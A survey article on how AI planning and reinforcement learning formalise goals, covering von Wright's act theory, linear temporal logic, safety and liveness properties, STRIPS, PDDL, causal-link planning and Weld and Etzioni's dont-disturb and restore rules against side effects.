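# Achievement, maintenance and temporally extended goals in AI planning and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

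## Goals, traces and the readings of "make it the case that p"

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes which actions an agent should take to achieve a given goal. A planner receives a description of the current state of the world, the actions available to the agent with their effects, and the goal. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead tries actions, receives a numerical score and gradually adjusts its behaviour. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one trained agent accepts many different goals as input. Both fields have to turn an instruction of the form "make it the case that p", where p is a statement about the world, into a condition that a computer can check. Researchers have done this in several ways, and a robot that satisfies the instruction under one interpretation may fail it under another.

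### The crate and the cold room

Suppose a warehouse robot must get a crate into a cold room. The robot and the crate start in the loading bay, and the cold room's door is closed. A *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. Four facts are enough here: whether the door is open, whether the robot is holding the crate, whether the robot is in the cold room, and whether the crate is in the cold room. All four are false at the start. Four yes-or-no facts allow sixteen states, but a few can never occur, such as one where the robot holds a crate that is in a different room. The model omits the cold room's temperature, so the planner cannot take it into account.

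An *action* changes the state. Planning formalisms usually describe an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and its effects. For example, carrying the crate in requires an open door and the crate in the gripper, and its effect is that both robot and crate are inside. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions fixed before execution, such as opening the door, picking up the crate, carrying it in and putting it down.

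The sequence of states a plan produces is its *trace*. This plan's trace has five states, counting the initial one. If p is "the crate is in the cold room", and 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the values of p along the trace are 00011. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024), a paper on software agents that pursue several goals at once, distinguishes the trace from the *path*, which lists the actions as well as the states. Suppose the robot can open the door by its handle or by ramming it, and the model does not represent damage to the door. The two paths differ but their traces are identical, so a condition on the trace cannot express a preference for using the handle.

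A fixed plan works as long as the world behaves as the model predicts. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deterministic State-Transition Systems* that deterministic models are comparatively easy to build and use, but grant that most real environments violate some of their assumptions. For example, if a worker shuts the door while the robot is picking up the crate, the robot cannot carry out the third action of its plan. A *policy* can handle this because it is a rule that chooses an action based on the current state, and on the goal if there are several. A robot following a policy can therefore reopen the door when it finds it closed.

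In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each step, and the learning procedure searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The timing of the reward then determines the goal. If the robot receives one point when the crate first arrives in the cold room, it loses nothing by carrying the crate straight out again, whereas if it receives one point for every step that the crate spends there, it collects more by leaving the crate in the room.

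### A result without an agent

"The crate is in the cold room" is a sentence with no robot in it. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *Norm and action*, examined what separates a sentence of this kind from the description of an act, because he wanted to build a logic of obligation and permission and needed a clear notion of what a person is obliged or permitted to do. In the chapter *Act and Ability* he considers two successive occasions. On the first, p is either true or false. By the second, it would either change or stay as it is if no agent interfered. That makes four cases, with one elementary act for each. Let p now be "the door is open":

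| p at first | Without the agent | Elementary act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | p stays false | producing p | opening a closed door |
| true | p stays true | destroying p | closing an open door |
| true | p becomes false | preserving p | holding open a door that a spring would shut |
| false | p becomes true | suppressing p | holding shut a door that would swing open |

Von Wright writes the act of producing p as d(¬pTp) and the act of preserving p as d(pTp), where d stands for doing, ¬ means "not" and T marks the transition from one occasion to the next.

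The second column of the table matters most, because whether anybody performed an act depends on what would have happened otherwise. Von Wright argues that if a spring pulls a door open as soon as it closes, there is no such act as opening that door, although the door stands open. The same state can come from an act of producing it, an act of preserving it, a *forbearance* (his word for leaving undone something one is able to do), or nobody's conduct at all. A goal condition specifies only the state. The goal "the door is open" therefore holds if the robot opened the door, if the robot is holding it against a spring that would close it, or if a worker wedged it open an hour before the robot started.

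Von Wright also separates the *result* of an act from its *consequences*. The result is part of the act by definition, so nobody has opened a window unless the window ends up open. A consequence follows causally, as when the room then gets colder. Which changes count as results depends on how the act is described. Cooling the room is also an act, perhaps done with the same arm movements, and its result is the lower temperature. In the cold room example, the open door is the result of opening it, and the rising temperature is a consequence. If the stated goal is only about the crate, both are *side effects*, changes that the agent makes and that the goal neither requires nor forbids.

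According to the chapter *The Logic of Action*, the four acts also exclude one another on a single occasion. For example, producing p requires a world without p, while preserving it requires a world with p. "Make it so and keep it so" therefore takes at least two successive acts, and a description of one state cannot express it. According to the same chapter, an agent may also be able to perform one of these acts but not another. A child may have learnt to open a window but not to close it, and similarly a robot that can bring p about may have no means of keeping it.

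### Next, eventually, always, until

Conditions on sequences of states require a separate language, and Pnueli (1977) proposed one for computer programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. The classical theory of program correctness dealt with programs that start, compute and stop, and it was of little use for an operating system, which is meant to keep running. Pnueli modelled an execution as a sequence of states and reduced the prevalent notions of correctness to two: invariance, which means that a property holds throughout, and eventuality, which means that whenever one situation arises, another is guaranteed to follow at some point. He added that the model covers any system that evolves in discrete steps, including programs that drive robots.

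Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic of traces that developed from this work. Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, define its four operators. Each formula is true or false at a given position in a trace, and the operators look forward from that position:

- ○p, "next p": p is true in the next state.
- ◇p, "eventually p" or "sometime p": p is true now or in some later state.
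- □p, "always p": p is true now and in every later state.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or in some later state, and p is true in every state before that one.

Many authors write X, F and G for the first three. The until operator is stricter than the English word, since p U q is false if q never holds, however long p does. Where that is too strict, Manna and Pnueli use the weaker □p ∨ (p U q), where ∨ means "or". This formula is true if p holds until q does, or if p holds for ever.

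The formula "the door is closed U the robot is holding the crate" rules out the plan given above, in which the robot opens the door first, and allows the plan in which it picks up the crate first. Both plans have four actions and put the crate in the room. The second lets in less warm air, but neither the goal nor the model includes warm air.

The operators also combine, and their order matters. ◇□p means that from some moment on, p is permanently true. □◇p means that at every moment, p is true then or later, so on an infinite trace p is true infinitely often. A door that opens and shuts forever satisfies □◇(the door is open) but not ◇□(the door is open).

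### Four traces

Let p again be "the crate is in the cold room", and compare four short traces. In 0010, the robot takes the crate in and then out again. In 0101, it takes the crate in, out and in again. In 0111, it takes the crate in and leaves it there. In 1111, the crate is inside from the start and stays there. "Make it the case that p" has at least four readings, each of which accepts a different set of these traces. In the formulas, ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". On a finite trace, "always" means "through the last state", though this convention has complications.

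| Reading | Formula | 0010 | 0101 | 0111 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sometime p | ◇p | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p at the end | ◇□p | no | yes | yes | yes |
| reach p and keep it from first arrival | ◇p ∧ □(p → □p) | no | no | yes | yes |
| always p | □p | no | no | no | yes |

STRIPS, the 1971 planner from which most later planning languages descend, uses the reading "p at the end". This is a natural choice for a robot that rearranges boxes. But if the crate holds frozen goods, 0101 is a failure because the goods spend the third state in the loading bay, even though the trace satisfies a condition on the last state. No plan can satisfy the strictest reading, "always p", because the crate starts outside. The owner of the goods probably intends the third reading, which requires p to hold from the crate's first arrival onward.

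The trace 1111 satisfies every formula in the table, even if the robot did nothing. For von Wright, an agent preserves p only if p would otherwise have stopped being true, whereas the LTL formula □p is true whether the robot kept p true or nothing ever threatened it.

### Kinds of goal

An *achievement goal* requires p to become true, either at some moment or at the end, depending on the formalism. A *maintenance goal* requires p to stay true over a period, or to be restored whenever it fails. Under the first reading, "Keep the door closed" forbids every delivery, while under the second the robot may open the door as long as it shuts it again. A *temporally extended goal* is a condition on the whole trace, not only on its last state. This includes maintenance over a period and combinations of achievement and maintenance. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* gives the example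 of travelling to a location without ever exceeding a gradient of 5%. Strictly speaking, "sometime p" is also a temporally extended goal, since one cannot tell from the last state of 0010 that the crate was ever inside.

Researchers in agent programming, who design languages for software agents with explicit goals, classify goals by the pattern of their LTL formulas. For example, *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) describes a calendar assistant that must book a meeting and keep it booked. Its goal is written ◇(s ∧ (a U m)), which means that at some point the meeting is scheduled (s), and from then on the participants stay available (a) until it takes place (m).

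### Safety and liveness

Verification research uses another division, based on how a trace can fail. Informally, a *safety* property means that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property means that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both formally in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property P as a set of infinite traces and a program that stops as repeating its final state forever, so "p at the end" can be written as ◇□p.

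P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix with no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation in P. So "always p" is a safety property, while "sometime p" and "p at the end" are liveness properties.

"Reach p and keep it from first arrival" combines the safety property that the crate never leaves once it is in with the liveness property that the crate gets in at all, and is itself neither a safety nor a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every trace except those that are in S but not in P. P is then the intersection of S and L. L is a liveness property because otherwise some finite beginning would have all its continuations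 in S and none in P. Removing those continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which is impossible because S is the smallest.

The distinction between safety and liveness matters to anyone who supervises a robot. A monitor can report a breach of a safety property because the breach occurs at an identifiable moment. No finite observation can refute a liveness property, since a robot that has spent a thousand states in the loading bay may still deliver the crate. Adding a deadline turns this goal into a safety property, because "the crate is inside within ten steps" has been violated for good once ten steps have passed without the crate being inside. Safety properties alone are rarely enough to make a robot do useful work. For example, a robot can avoid letting warm air into the cold room by never leaving its charging station.

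### What "make it the case that p" leaves open

The order to get the crate into the cold room leaves four questions open, and formalisms for goals differ in how they answer them.

1. *Which means may the agent use?* Ramming the door and turning the handle lead to the same p. A formula can exclude one of them only if the state records what the agent did. Dastani and colleagues use a proposition done(a) for this purpose, which is true when the agent has performed the action a.
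2. *What happens to everything the goal does not mention?* After the delivery the door is still open. Closing it would make the plan one action longer, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan will leave it open.
3. *How long must p hold?* The four traces give four answers, and an instruction in ordinary language seldom settles which of them the speaker meant.
4. *What gives way in a conflict?* Suppose the robot also has orders to keep the cold room below −18 °C, and on a hot day every possible delivery lets the temperature rise above that. A formalism can treat the task as unsolvable, let the delivery override the limit, or put a price on each degree and weigh it against the value of the delivery.

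## 1971 to 1998: a goal as a condition on the final state

Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a planner for a robot that moves between rooms and rearranges boxes. For many years, most research on automated planning used its way of describing actions, and with it the assumption that a goal p must be true at the end of the plan.

### World models, operators and goals

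STRIPS represents a state as a *world model*, a set of formulas in first-order logic. For example, AT(B, b) means that box B is at location b, and ATR(a) means that the robot is at location a. A world model can also contain general rules, such as the rule that no object is in two places at once.

An *operator* is the planner's description of an action. It has a precondition, a *delete list* of formulas that may no longer be true after the action, and an *add list* of formulas that become true. This is the operator for pushing object k from place m to place n:

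- Precondition: ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m)
- Delete list: ATR(m), AT(k, m)
- Add list: ATR(n), AT(k, n)

The goal is also a formula. "Get boxes B and C to location a" is written as AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a). STRIPS solves a problem when it finds a sequence of operators that leads to a world model from which a theorem prover can derive the goal formula.

To find the sequence, STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the initial world model. If the proof fails, the unfinished proof shows which formulas are missing. STRIPS then looks for an operator whose add list would supply one of them and makes that operator's precondition a new subgoal. Fikes and Nilsson took this strategy, means-ends analysis, from the earlier program GPS.

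### The cold room as a planning problem

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) defines a planning problem whose facts contain no variables as a tuple ⟨P, O, I, G⟩. P is a finite set of facts, and a state is the subset of P that is true. O is a finite set of operators, I is the initial state, and G specifies which facts must be true at the end and which must be false. If an operator's preconditions hold in state S, applying it adds the facts in its add list to S and then removes those in its delete list. A solution is a finite sequence of operators that leads from I to a state satisfying G.

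For the cold room, P contains the four facts from the previous section, here named *open*, *holding*, *robot-in* and *crate-in*. Since all four start out false, I is the empty set. Five operators are enough:

| Operator | Must be true | Must be false | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | – | open | open | – |
| pick-up | – | holding, robot-in, crate-in | holding | – |
| carry-in | open, holding | robot-in | robot-in, crate-in | – |
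| put-down | holding | – | – | holding |
| close-door | open | – | – | open |

Let the goal be *crate-in*. Only carry-in adds this fact, and it needs *open* and *holding*, which become subgoals. The operator open-door supplies the first and pick-up the second, and the robot can perform both from the start. The states are then:

1. ∅
2. {open}
3. {open, holding}
4. {open, holding, robot-in, crate-in}

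The goal is true in the fourth state, so the search stops there, with the crate still in the gripper. If the user wants the robot to put the crate down, the goal has to be "*crate-in* and not *holding*". The planner then adds put-down at the end, which gives the four-action plan from the previous section and the final state {open, robot-in, crate-in}.

### The frame problem

The delete and add lists were a response to a difficulty with an earlier planner at the same institute. Cordell Green had described the effects of actions in logic and left all the planning to a theorem prover. In *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the paper, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain that Green's system needed a special axiom for every relation that an action did *not* affect, such as an axiom stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After each move in a candidate plan, the prover might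 then have to prove again that a given box had not moved. The problem of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged is called the *frame problem*.

The cold room has five operators and four facts, which makes twenty operator-fact pairs. The table lists changes for six of them, so Green's method would need statements about the other fourteen. The robot's real environment was much larger, with about 160 axioms for a typical state.

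Nilsson and Fikes decided to list only what each action changes and assume that everything else stays the same. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) calls this the *STRIPS assumption* and describes the operator representation built on it as arguably the main technical contribution of the work. It also made planning faster. STRIPS easily found a four-step plan for gathering three boxes in one place, a version of the problem that Green's program could not solve.

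The STRIPS assumption also lets the planner predict side effects. No operator after open-door deletes *open*, so the planner can predict that the door will be open at the end. The goal does not mention the door, so a plan is equally correct whether or not it ends with close-door. Of the sixteen combinations of the four facts, four satisfy "*crate-in* and not *holding*", and the definition of a solution does not rank them.

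One of Fikes and Nilsson's own test problems had the same feature. The robot had to turn on a light switch that was too high for it to reach. In the plan that STRIPS found, the robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. The real robot could not climb or operate switches, so this problem tested only the planner. At the end of the plan, the box has moved and the robot is standing on it. The operators' lists record both changes, but the goal is only that the switch is on. The plan is therefore a solution, although Fikes and Nilsson describe it as non-optimal because the first climb achieves nothing.

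### Means, intermediate states and persistence

A final-state goal does not itself restrict how the planner reaches it, so the planner may use any operator whose preconditions hold. An operator ram-door with the same lists as open-door would serve just as well. If the modeller adds *damaged* to ram-door's add list, the planner will predict the damage but still accept the plan.

Each intermediate state only has to satisfy the next operator's precondition. So if the robot can also carry the crate out, a plan that takes the crate in, out and in again is a solution.

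The goal also places no requirement on what happens after the plan ends. In the model, the crate stays in the cold room because only the agent's actions can move it. Since no fact changes unless the agent acts, the agent never has anything to preserve in von Wright's sense. Such a model can represent a door with a closing spring only if the modeller attaches the spring's effect to one of the agent's actions.

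### The Sussman anomaly and causal links

The agent's own actions can still undo what it has achieved, and planners needed a way to prevent this. Such deletions are a large part of what makes planning hard. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. This puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size. If operators only add facts, the problem is NP-complete, which is generally believed to be easier. No fact is ever lost then, so a shortest plan never has more steps than there are facts. With deletions, a shortest plan for n facts can be much longer, though it always has fewer than 2ⁿ steps because it never visits a state twice. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still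 unknown whether planning is NP-complete when each operator has one precondition and one effect.

The *Sussman anomaly* is the standard example of goals that interfere with each other. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and the robot can move only one block at a time. A planner that completes one half of the goal before starting on the other has to undo the first half, whichever it chooses. If it starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. If it starts with B on C, it puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to remove both to reach A.

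One remedy is to *protect* each achieved subgoal by rejecting later actions that would delete it. Here, protecting "A on B" only exposes a dead end, because B cannot move with A on top of it. The planner must still change the order of its actions.

Later planners postponed decisions about the order of actions. *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) describes refinement, which builds a plan by gradually adding actions and constraints. In *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm*, an unfinished plan consists of actions, *causal links*, and constraints on the actions' order and parameters. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true for another action that needs it. If a third action could come between the two and delete the fact, it *threatens* the link. The planner then places the third action before the first or after the second.

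This procedure solves the Sussman anomaly with three actions:

- Moving C to the table requires that C is clear, and it makes A clear.
- Moving B onto C requires that B and C are clear, and afterwards C is no longer clear.
- Moving A onto B requires that A and B are clear, and afterwards B is no longer clear.

Moving B onto C threatens the condition that C is clear, which the first action needs, so it has to come after that action. Moving A onto B threatens the condition that B is clear, which moving B onto C needs, so it has to come last. These two constraints leave only one order, which is the correct plan.

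A causal link is a kind of maintenance, because the planner keeps a fact true over a period, but the period ends once the action that has the fact as a precondition has taken place. For example, B has to be clear until the robot moves it, and the next action then covers it. Only links to the goal last until the end of the plan. In the cold room, a link protects *open* from open-door until carry-in, and afterwards the planner may leave the door open or close it. The planner creates links only to protect preconditions and goals, so a user cannot use them to require that the door be shut whenever nobody is passing through.

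### Execution monitoring on Shakey

The group developed STRIPS for a robot called Shakey. The robot's actions often had results that the planner had not predicted, so the group wrote a second program, PLANEX, to supervise the execution of plans. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how PLANEX works.

For each step, the system computes a *kernel*, the set of facts that must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. For the four-action delivery, the kernels are:

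| Next action | Kernel |
|---|---|
| open-door | door closed, gripper empty, robot and crate outside |
| pick-up | door open, gripper empty, robot and crate outside |
| carry-in | door open, robot outside and holding the crate |
| put-down | robot holding the crate, crate inside |
| none (goal) | gripper empty, crate inside |

After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels backwards from the goal and carries out the action that belongs to the first true one. If a worker closes the door before the robot has picked up the crate, the kernel for open-door is true and the robot opens the door again. If a worker has already put the crate in the cold room, the goal kernel is true and the robot stops. If the door closes while the robot is holding the crate, no kernel is true and STRIPS has to make a new plan. According to Fikes and colleagues, a few actions that lead back to the original plan are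 usually enough, and here open-door alone is enough.

The monitor can restore some facts that become false, but only those the plan still needs. "Door open" is missing from the last two kernels, so PLANEX does not check whether the door is open once the crate is inside. It also would not respond if the robot knocked something over on the way, unless a later action depended on it. Fikes and colleagues distinguish an operator's "important effects" from its side effects, but they do so by what the plan needs, not by what people would mind. Execution ends once the goal kernel is true, and PLANEX does not respond if someone later takes the crate out.

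Looking back in 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called STRIPS "extremely limited". It assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that only the planned actions changed the world, and that actions were effectively instantaneous. They also considered its solution to the frame problem vague and flawed, and noted that the monitor did not allow for sensor errors. They suggested that such severe simplifications may have been necessary for early progress. They did not list the restriction of goals to the final state among its limitations.

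### The goal field of PDDL

In 1998, a committee defined the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) for a competition, so that researchers could compare planners on the same problems. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) still calls it the de facto standard for planning problems without task hierarchies. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), divides a planning task into a *domain*, which contains the available actions, and a *problem*, which contains an initial situation and a goal. For an ordinary goal, a solution is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the initial situation and that makes the goal true in the resulting situation. The manual also adopts the STRIPS assumption that facts persist unless an action changes them.

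Its introductory example involves a briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck. All three are at home, with the paycheck in the briefcase. The owner wants the briefcase and the dictionary at the office but wants to keep the paycheck at home. The goal is:

`(and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home))`

The obvious plan has three actions: put the dictionary in the briefcase, take the paycheck out, and move the briefcase to the office. A six-action plan is also correct. The agent puts in the dictionary, moves the briefcase to the office, takes out the dictionary, moves the briefcase home, takes out the paycheck, and moves the briefcase back to the office. In this plan the paycheck travels to the office and back, which "keep the paycheck at home" would normally rule out in ordinary English.

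The 1998 language also had an optional field for safety constraints, which were related to the don't-disturb rules that researchers had proposed in 1994. It allowed maintenance conditions while compound actions were being executed. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, a list of the language's defining documents, the subset for the 2000 competition omitted safety constraints and hierarchical actions, neither of which the first competition had used.

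### Putting prohibitions into the model

A defender of final-state goals can reply that they are sufficient if the modeller encodes the other requirements in the domain. To forbid ramming the door, the modeller can leave ram-door out of the domain or give it a precondition that is never true. A rule about the past requires an extra fact to record what happened. If the crate must never leave the cold room once it is inside, the modeller adds a fact *left*, puts it on the add list of every action that takes the crate out, and requires "not *left*" in the goal. A plan that takes the crate in, out and in again then fails because *left* is true in the final state. The same method works for any rule about a plan's history that a computer can check with a fixed amount of memory.

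The reply is correct, but the modeller must then find every action in the domain that could break the rule, and whoever later adds another way of moving the crate out must remember to include *left*. If they forget, the planner will follow the STRIPS assumption and treat the fact as unchanged, without any warning. Ghallab and colleagues describe a similar burden in the 1998 manual. Unless the language lets the modeller derive some facts from others, each action definition has to describe every fact the action might affect, which they call a complex "domain engineering" problem. Each extra fact also enlarges the search, since it doubles the number of combinations the planner may have to consider.

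The method also blurs the distinction between what is impossible and what is forbidden, which the committee wanted to keep. A PDDL domain is supposed to express the "physics" of the world, meaning which actions are possible and what they do. If a precondition prevents the robot from opening the cold room on hot days, a reader cannot tell whether the door jams in the heat or the owner has forbidden opening it. The planner treats both cases the same way and reports that no plan exists, even if the owner would make an exception for an urgent delivery. In 2005, PDDL3 gave constraints a separate place in the language.

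## 1994: first rules against damage done on the way to a goal

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe two agents that do damage while achieving their goals. A construction robot told to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. The software example was close to their own work, since *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) presented an agent that operated a Unix computer with the same file commands a human user would type.

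The title refers to the First Law of science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. This law takes precedence over obeying orders. Weld and Etzioni wanted rules with a similar precedence that a planner could enforce with a reasonable amount of computation. They kept the usual assumptions of planners since STRIPS, including complete knowledge of the initial state. Each action description has to list every fact that the action changes.

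### Rules against new violations

A rule of the form dont-disturb(C) protects a condition C on states. For the disk, the rule is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Here f stands for any object, and isa(f, file) means that f exists as a file on the disk. The rule therefore requires everything that is on tape or on disk at the start to remain on at least one of the two.

For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the initial state and W_j the state after the j-th action. Let θ be a substitution that replaces the variables in C with particular objects, and let ⊨ mean "entails". A plan with n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n:

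if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then W_j ⊨ Cθ

In LTL, dont-disturb(C) is Cθ → □Cθ, evaluated at the first state. Planners that accept such formulas came a few years later. The condition before the arrow distinguishes the rule from "always C". Suppose C is the condition that all files belonging to a user named Gore are protected from reading, and one of them is already readable. "Always C" is then false whatever the agent does. Under dont-disturb(C), the agent must not make any more of Gore's files readable, but it need not protect the one that already is. Similarly, under the disk rule an agent may delete a temporary file it created, because that file was neither on disk nor on tape at the start.

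Any set of dont-disturb rules is consistent because the rules protect only conditions that are true in the initial state, so a plan with no actions breaks none of them. Ordinary constraints, which require conditions to be true over an interval, may contradict each other, and Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can detect this in every case.

Their own example is the rule dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which they read as forbidding any change to P for any object. Taken literally, their definition makes this rule forbid nothing, because a contradiction is not true of anything at the start. Forbidding every change to P takes two rules, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)), which are also consistent with each other. Consistent rules can still make the user's goal unachievable. No plan can follow these two rules and achieve a goal that requires changing P.

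### Four repairs

Planners that use causal links already check whether a new action would delete a fact that another action needs. Weld and Etzioni extend this check to their rules. Before adding an action, the planner computes violation(E, C) for each effect E and protected condition C. This is the condition under which E would break the rule. For example, violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) is ¬Q, because making P false breaks P ∨ Q only if Q is also false. If violation(E, C) is "false", there is no conflict.

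Suppose the planner considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the file paper.tex. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), so the violation condition is ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). The planner must now choose one of four repairs:

| Repair | When it is possible | What the planner does | For `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Adds the action unchanged | Impossible, because the file exists |
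| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition S | Adds the subgoal that S be false when the action starts | Impossible, because the deletion is unconditional |
| Evade | The planner can make the violation condition false | Adds subgoals that ensure it is false after the action | Copy the file to tape first |
| Refuse | Always | Drops the action and looks for another | Free disk space in some other way |

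Evasion produces the plan the user presumably wanted, which archives the file before deleting it. If the computer has no tape drive and the agent can free space only by deleting unarchived files, the planner finds no acceptable plan and the agent should refuse the request.

If carrying the crate into the cold room scratched the door frame only when the robot moved fast, the planner would use confrontation and make moving slowly a subgoal.

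Once the rule is in conjunctive normal form (an "and" of "or" statements), each call to the violation function takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of elementary facts in the action's effects and c is the number in the rule. For the disk rule and a command with one effect, that means about two comparisons. The effect on total planning time is harder to predict. Refusals may speed up planning by leaving fewer actions to consider, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never stop.

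These rules require less of the modeller than building prohibitions into the domain, because one rule applies to every action, including those added later, as long as the actions' effects are listed in full. But somebody still has to think of each rule. Research on penalties for side effects that nobody listed began much later.

### Cleaning up afterwards

A rule that must hold after every action is sometimes too strict. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and the user cares only that they are compressed again at the end. For such cases Weld and Etzioni introduce restore(C). A plan for the goal G satisfies this rule if, for every θ:

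if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then W_n ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The rule applies only to the final state W_n and makes an exception when the goal requires C to be false. As with dont-disturb, the comparison is with the initial state, so the agent need not clean up a mess that was there before it started.

A dont-disturb rule takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over a restore rule. If an agent can carry out a command only by leaving a file uncompressed, Weld and Etzioni want it to do so. Their definition permits less than they intend, because a goal such as "the file is printed" does not logically entail that the file is uncompressed. A plan that prints the file and leaves it uncompressed therefore violates the restore rule as defined, but the planner still accepts it.

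The pothole example shows that a rule's effect depends heavily on its wording. If dont-disturb protects "the highway is clear", the robot can never bring the steamroller onto the highway. If restore protects it, the robot may work, but its goal takes priority over clearing the road, even though a steamroller in traffic is dangerous. A better rule is dont-disturb("the highway is clear or closed to traffic"), which has the same structure as the disk rule. The robot can then evade a violation by closing the road first, and it cannot reopen the road until it has removed the equipment.

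The planner satisfies restore rules in two phases. It first finds a plan that achieves the goal and respects the dont-disturb rules, ignoring the restore rules. It then goes through the plan's actions, adds a clean-up goal for each violation of a restore rule, and tries to extend the plan to achieve these goals. If it runs out of ways to achieve one clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next. It also has to check the clean-up actions for new violations, since wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor.

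Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that this algorithm can fail even when a tidy plan exists. In the cold room, suppose a restore rule protects the undamaged door, and the robot can open the door by ramming it or by using the handle. If the first phase chooses ramming and no action repairs the door, the second phase fails, even though using the handle would have caused no damage. The planner could return to the first phase and try another plan, but it might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal.

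They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, such as searching compressed mail files. They suggest one reason is that most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. They also conjecture that clean-up goals seldom interfere with one another, so the planner can deal with them in any order. Neither argument applies to actions that cannot be undone, for which the user needs a dont-disturb rule.

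### Waste, inaction and open questions

Some goals legitimately require using things up, and a rule against any loss would block them. Weld and Etzioni suggested a further constraint, min-consume, which would require the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. They did not develop it, because the planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

Weld and Etzioni also left out the second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction. A rule could cover a user's conduct as well as the agent's, so that the agent would also clean up after the user or try to stop him from doing damage. But the agent does not know the user's goals and might tidy away something he is still using. It might also neglect useful work to look out for dangers, and they expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. *AutoRT* (2024), which describes a system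 for directing many robots with large pretrained models, adapted Asimov's laws and also omitted the inaction clause. It ranks the robot's self-protection above obedience, on the grounds that people's requests were currently a greater danger to the robots than the reverse.

Weld and Etzioni ended by asking whether rules of this kind are the right way to represent harm, how the safety of agents relates to software safety in general, and what guarantees a planner can give about its use of resources. They also asked whether a planner can handle trade-offs without the computationally demanding methods of decision theory. They considered the most important question to be how to relax the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that only the agent changes the world.

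### The alternatives they rejected

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, so it can express how bad each kind of damage is. Weld and Etzioni agreed that utility functions are more expressive than their rules. They objected that a planner using one must look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Their planner can stop at the first plan that achieves the goal and breaks no dont-disturb rule.

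Weld and Etzioni rejected a general temporal logic for a similar reason. An agent could use one to prove that each action is harmless before taking it, but such proofs are computationally intractable. They thought existing planners that accepted goals about periods of time were too inefficient. They also considered agents that react directly to their surroundings without planning. An engineer would have to make such an agent safe separately for each goal, and again for each user with a different idea of harm.

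### Goals as partial descriptions of a utility function

Steve Hanks, who worked in the same department, and Peter Haddawy tried to make utility functions practical for planners. The University of Washington lists their work as a June 1993 technical report, and the journal version, *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998), followed five years later. It starts from the observation that an ordinary goal already implies a utility function, with one high value if the goal holds at the end and one low value if it does not. Haddawy and Hanks had proved earlier that maximising the probability of achieving a goal is guaranteed to maximise expected utility only if the utility function has this two-valued form. An agent that cares about lateness, partial success or fuel therefore needs a richer function.

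They build this function from separate parts. In its simplest form, the utility of a trace c is:

U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + k_nU_n(c) + k_rU_r(c)

U₁ to U_n each measure how well the trace satisfies one goal, and U_r measures the use of resources such as fuel, money and equipment. The weights k set how much each part matters. A goal so defined describes part of the utility function, and the user must supply the weights and the value of partial success.

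A *deadline goal* requires a condition to be true by a certain time, and the value of achieving it can decline gradually after that. In one example, the value of delivering tomatoes falls slightly with each minute of delay. One plan has a 50% chance of delivering two tons in the first minute and a 50% chance of delivering one ton in each of the first two minutes. Another has a 40% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute and a 60% chance of delivering both in the second. Their expected utilities are 39.75/41 and 39.4/41, so the planner ranks the first plan higher.

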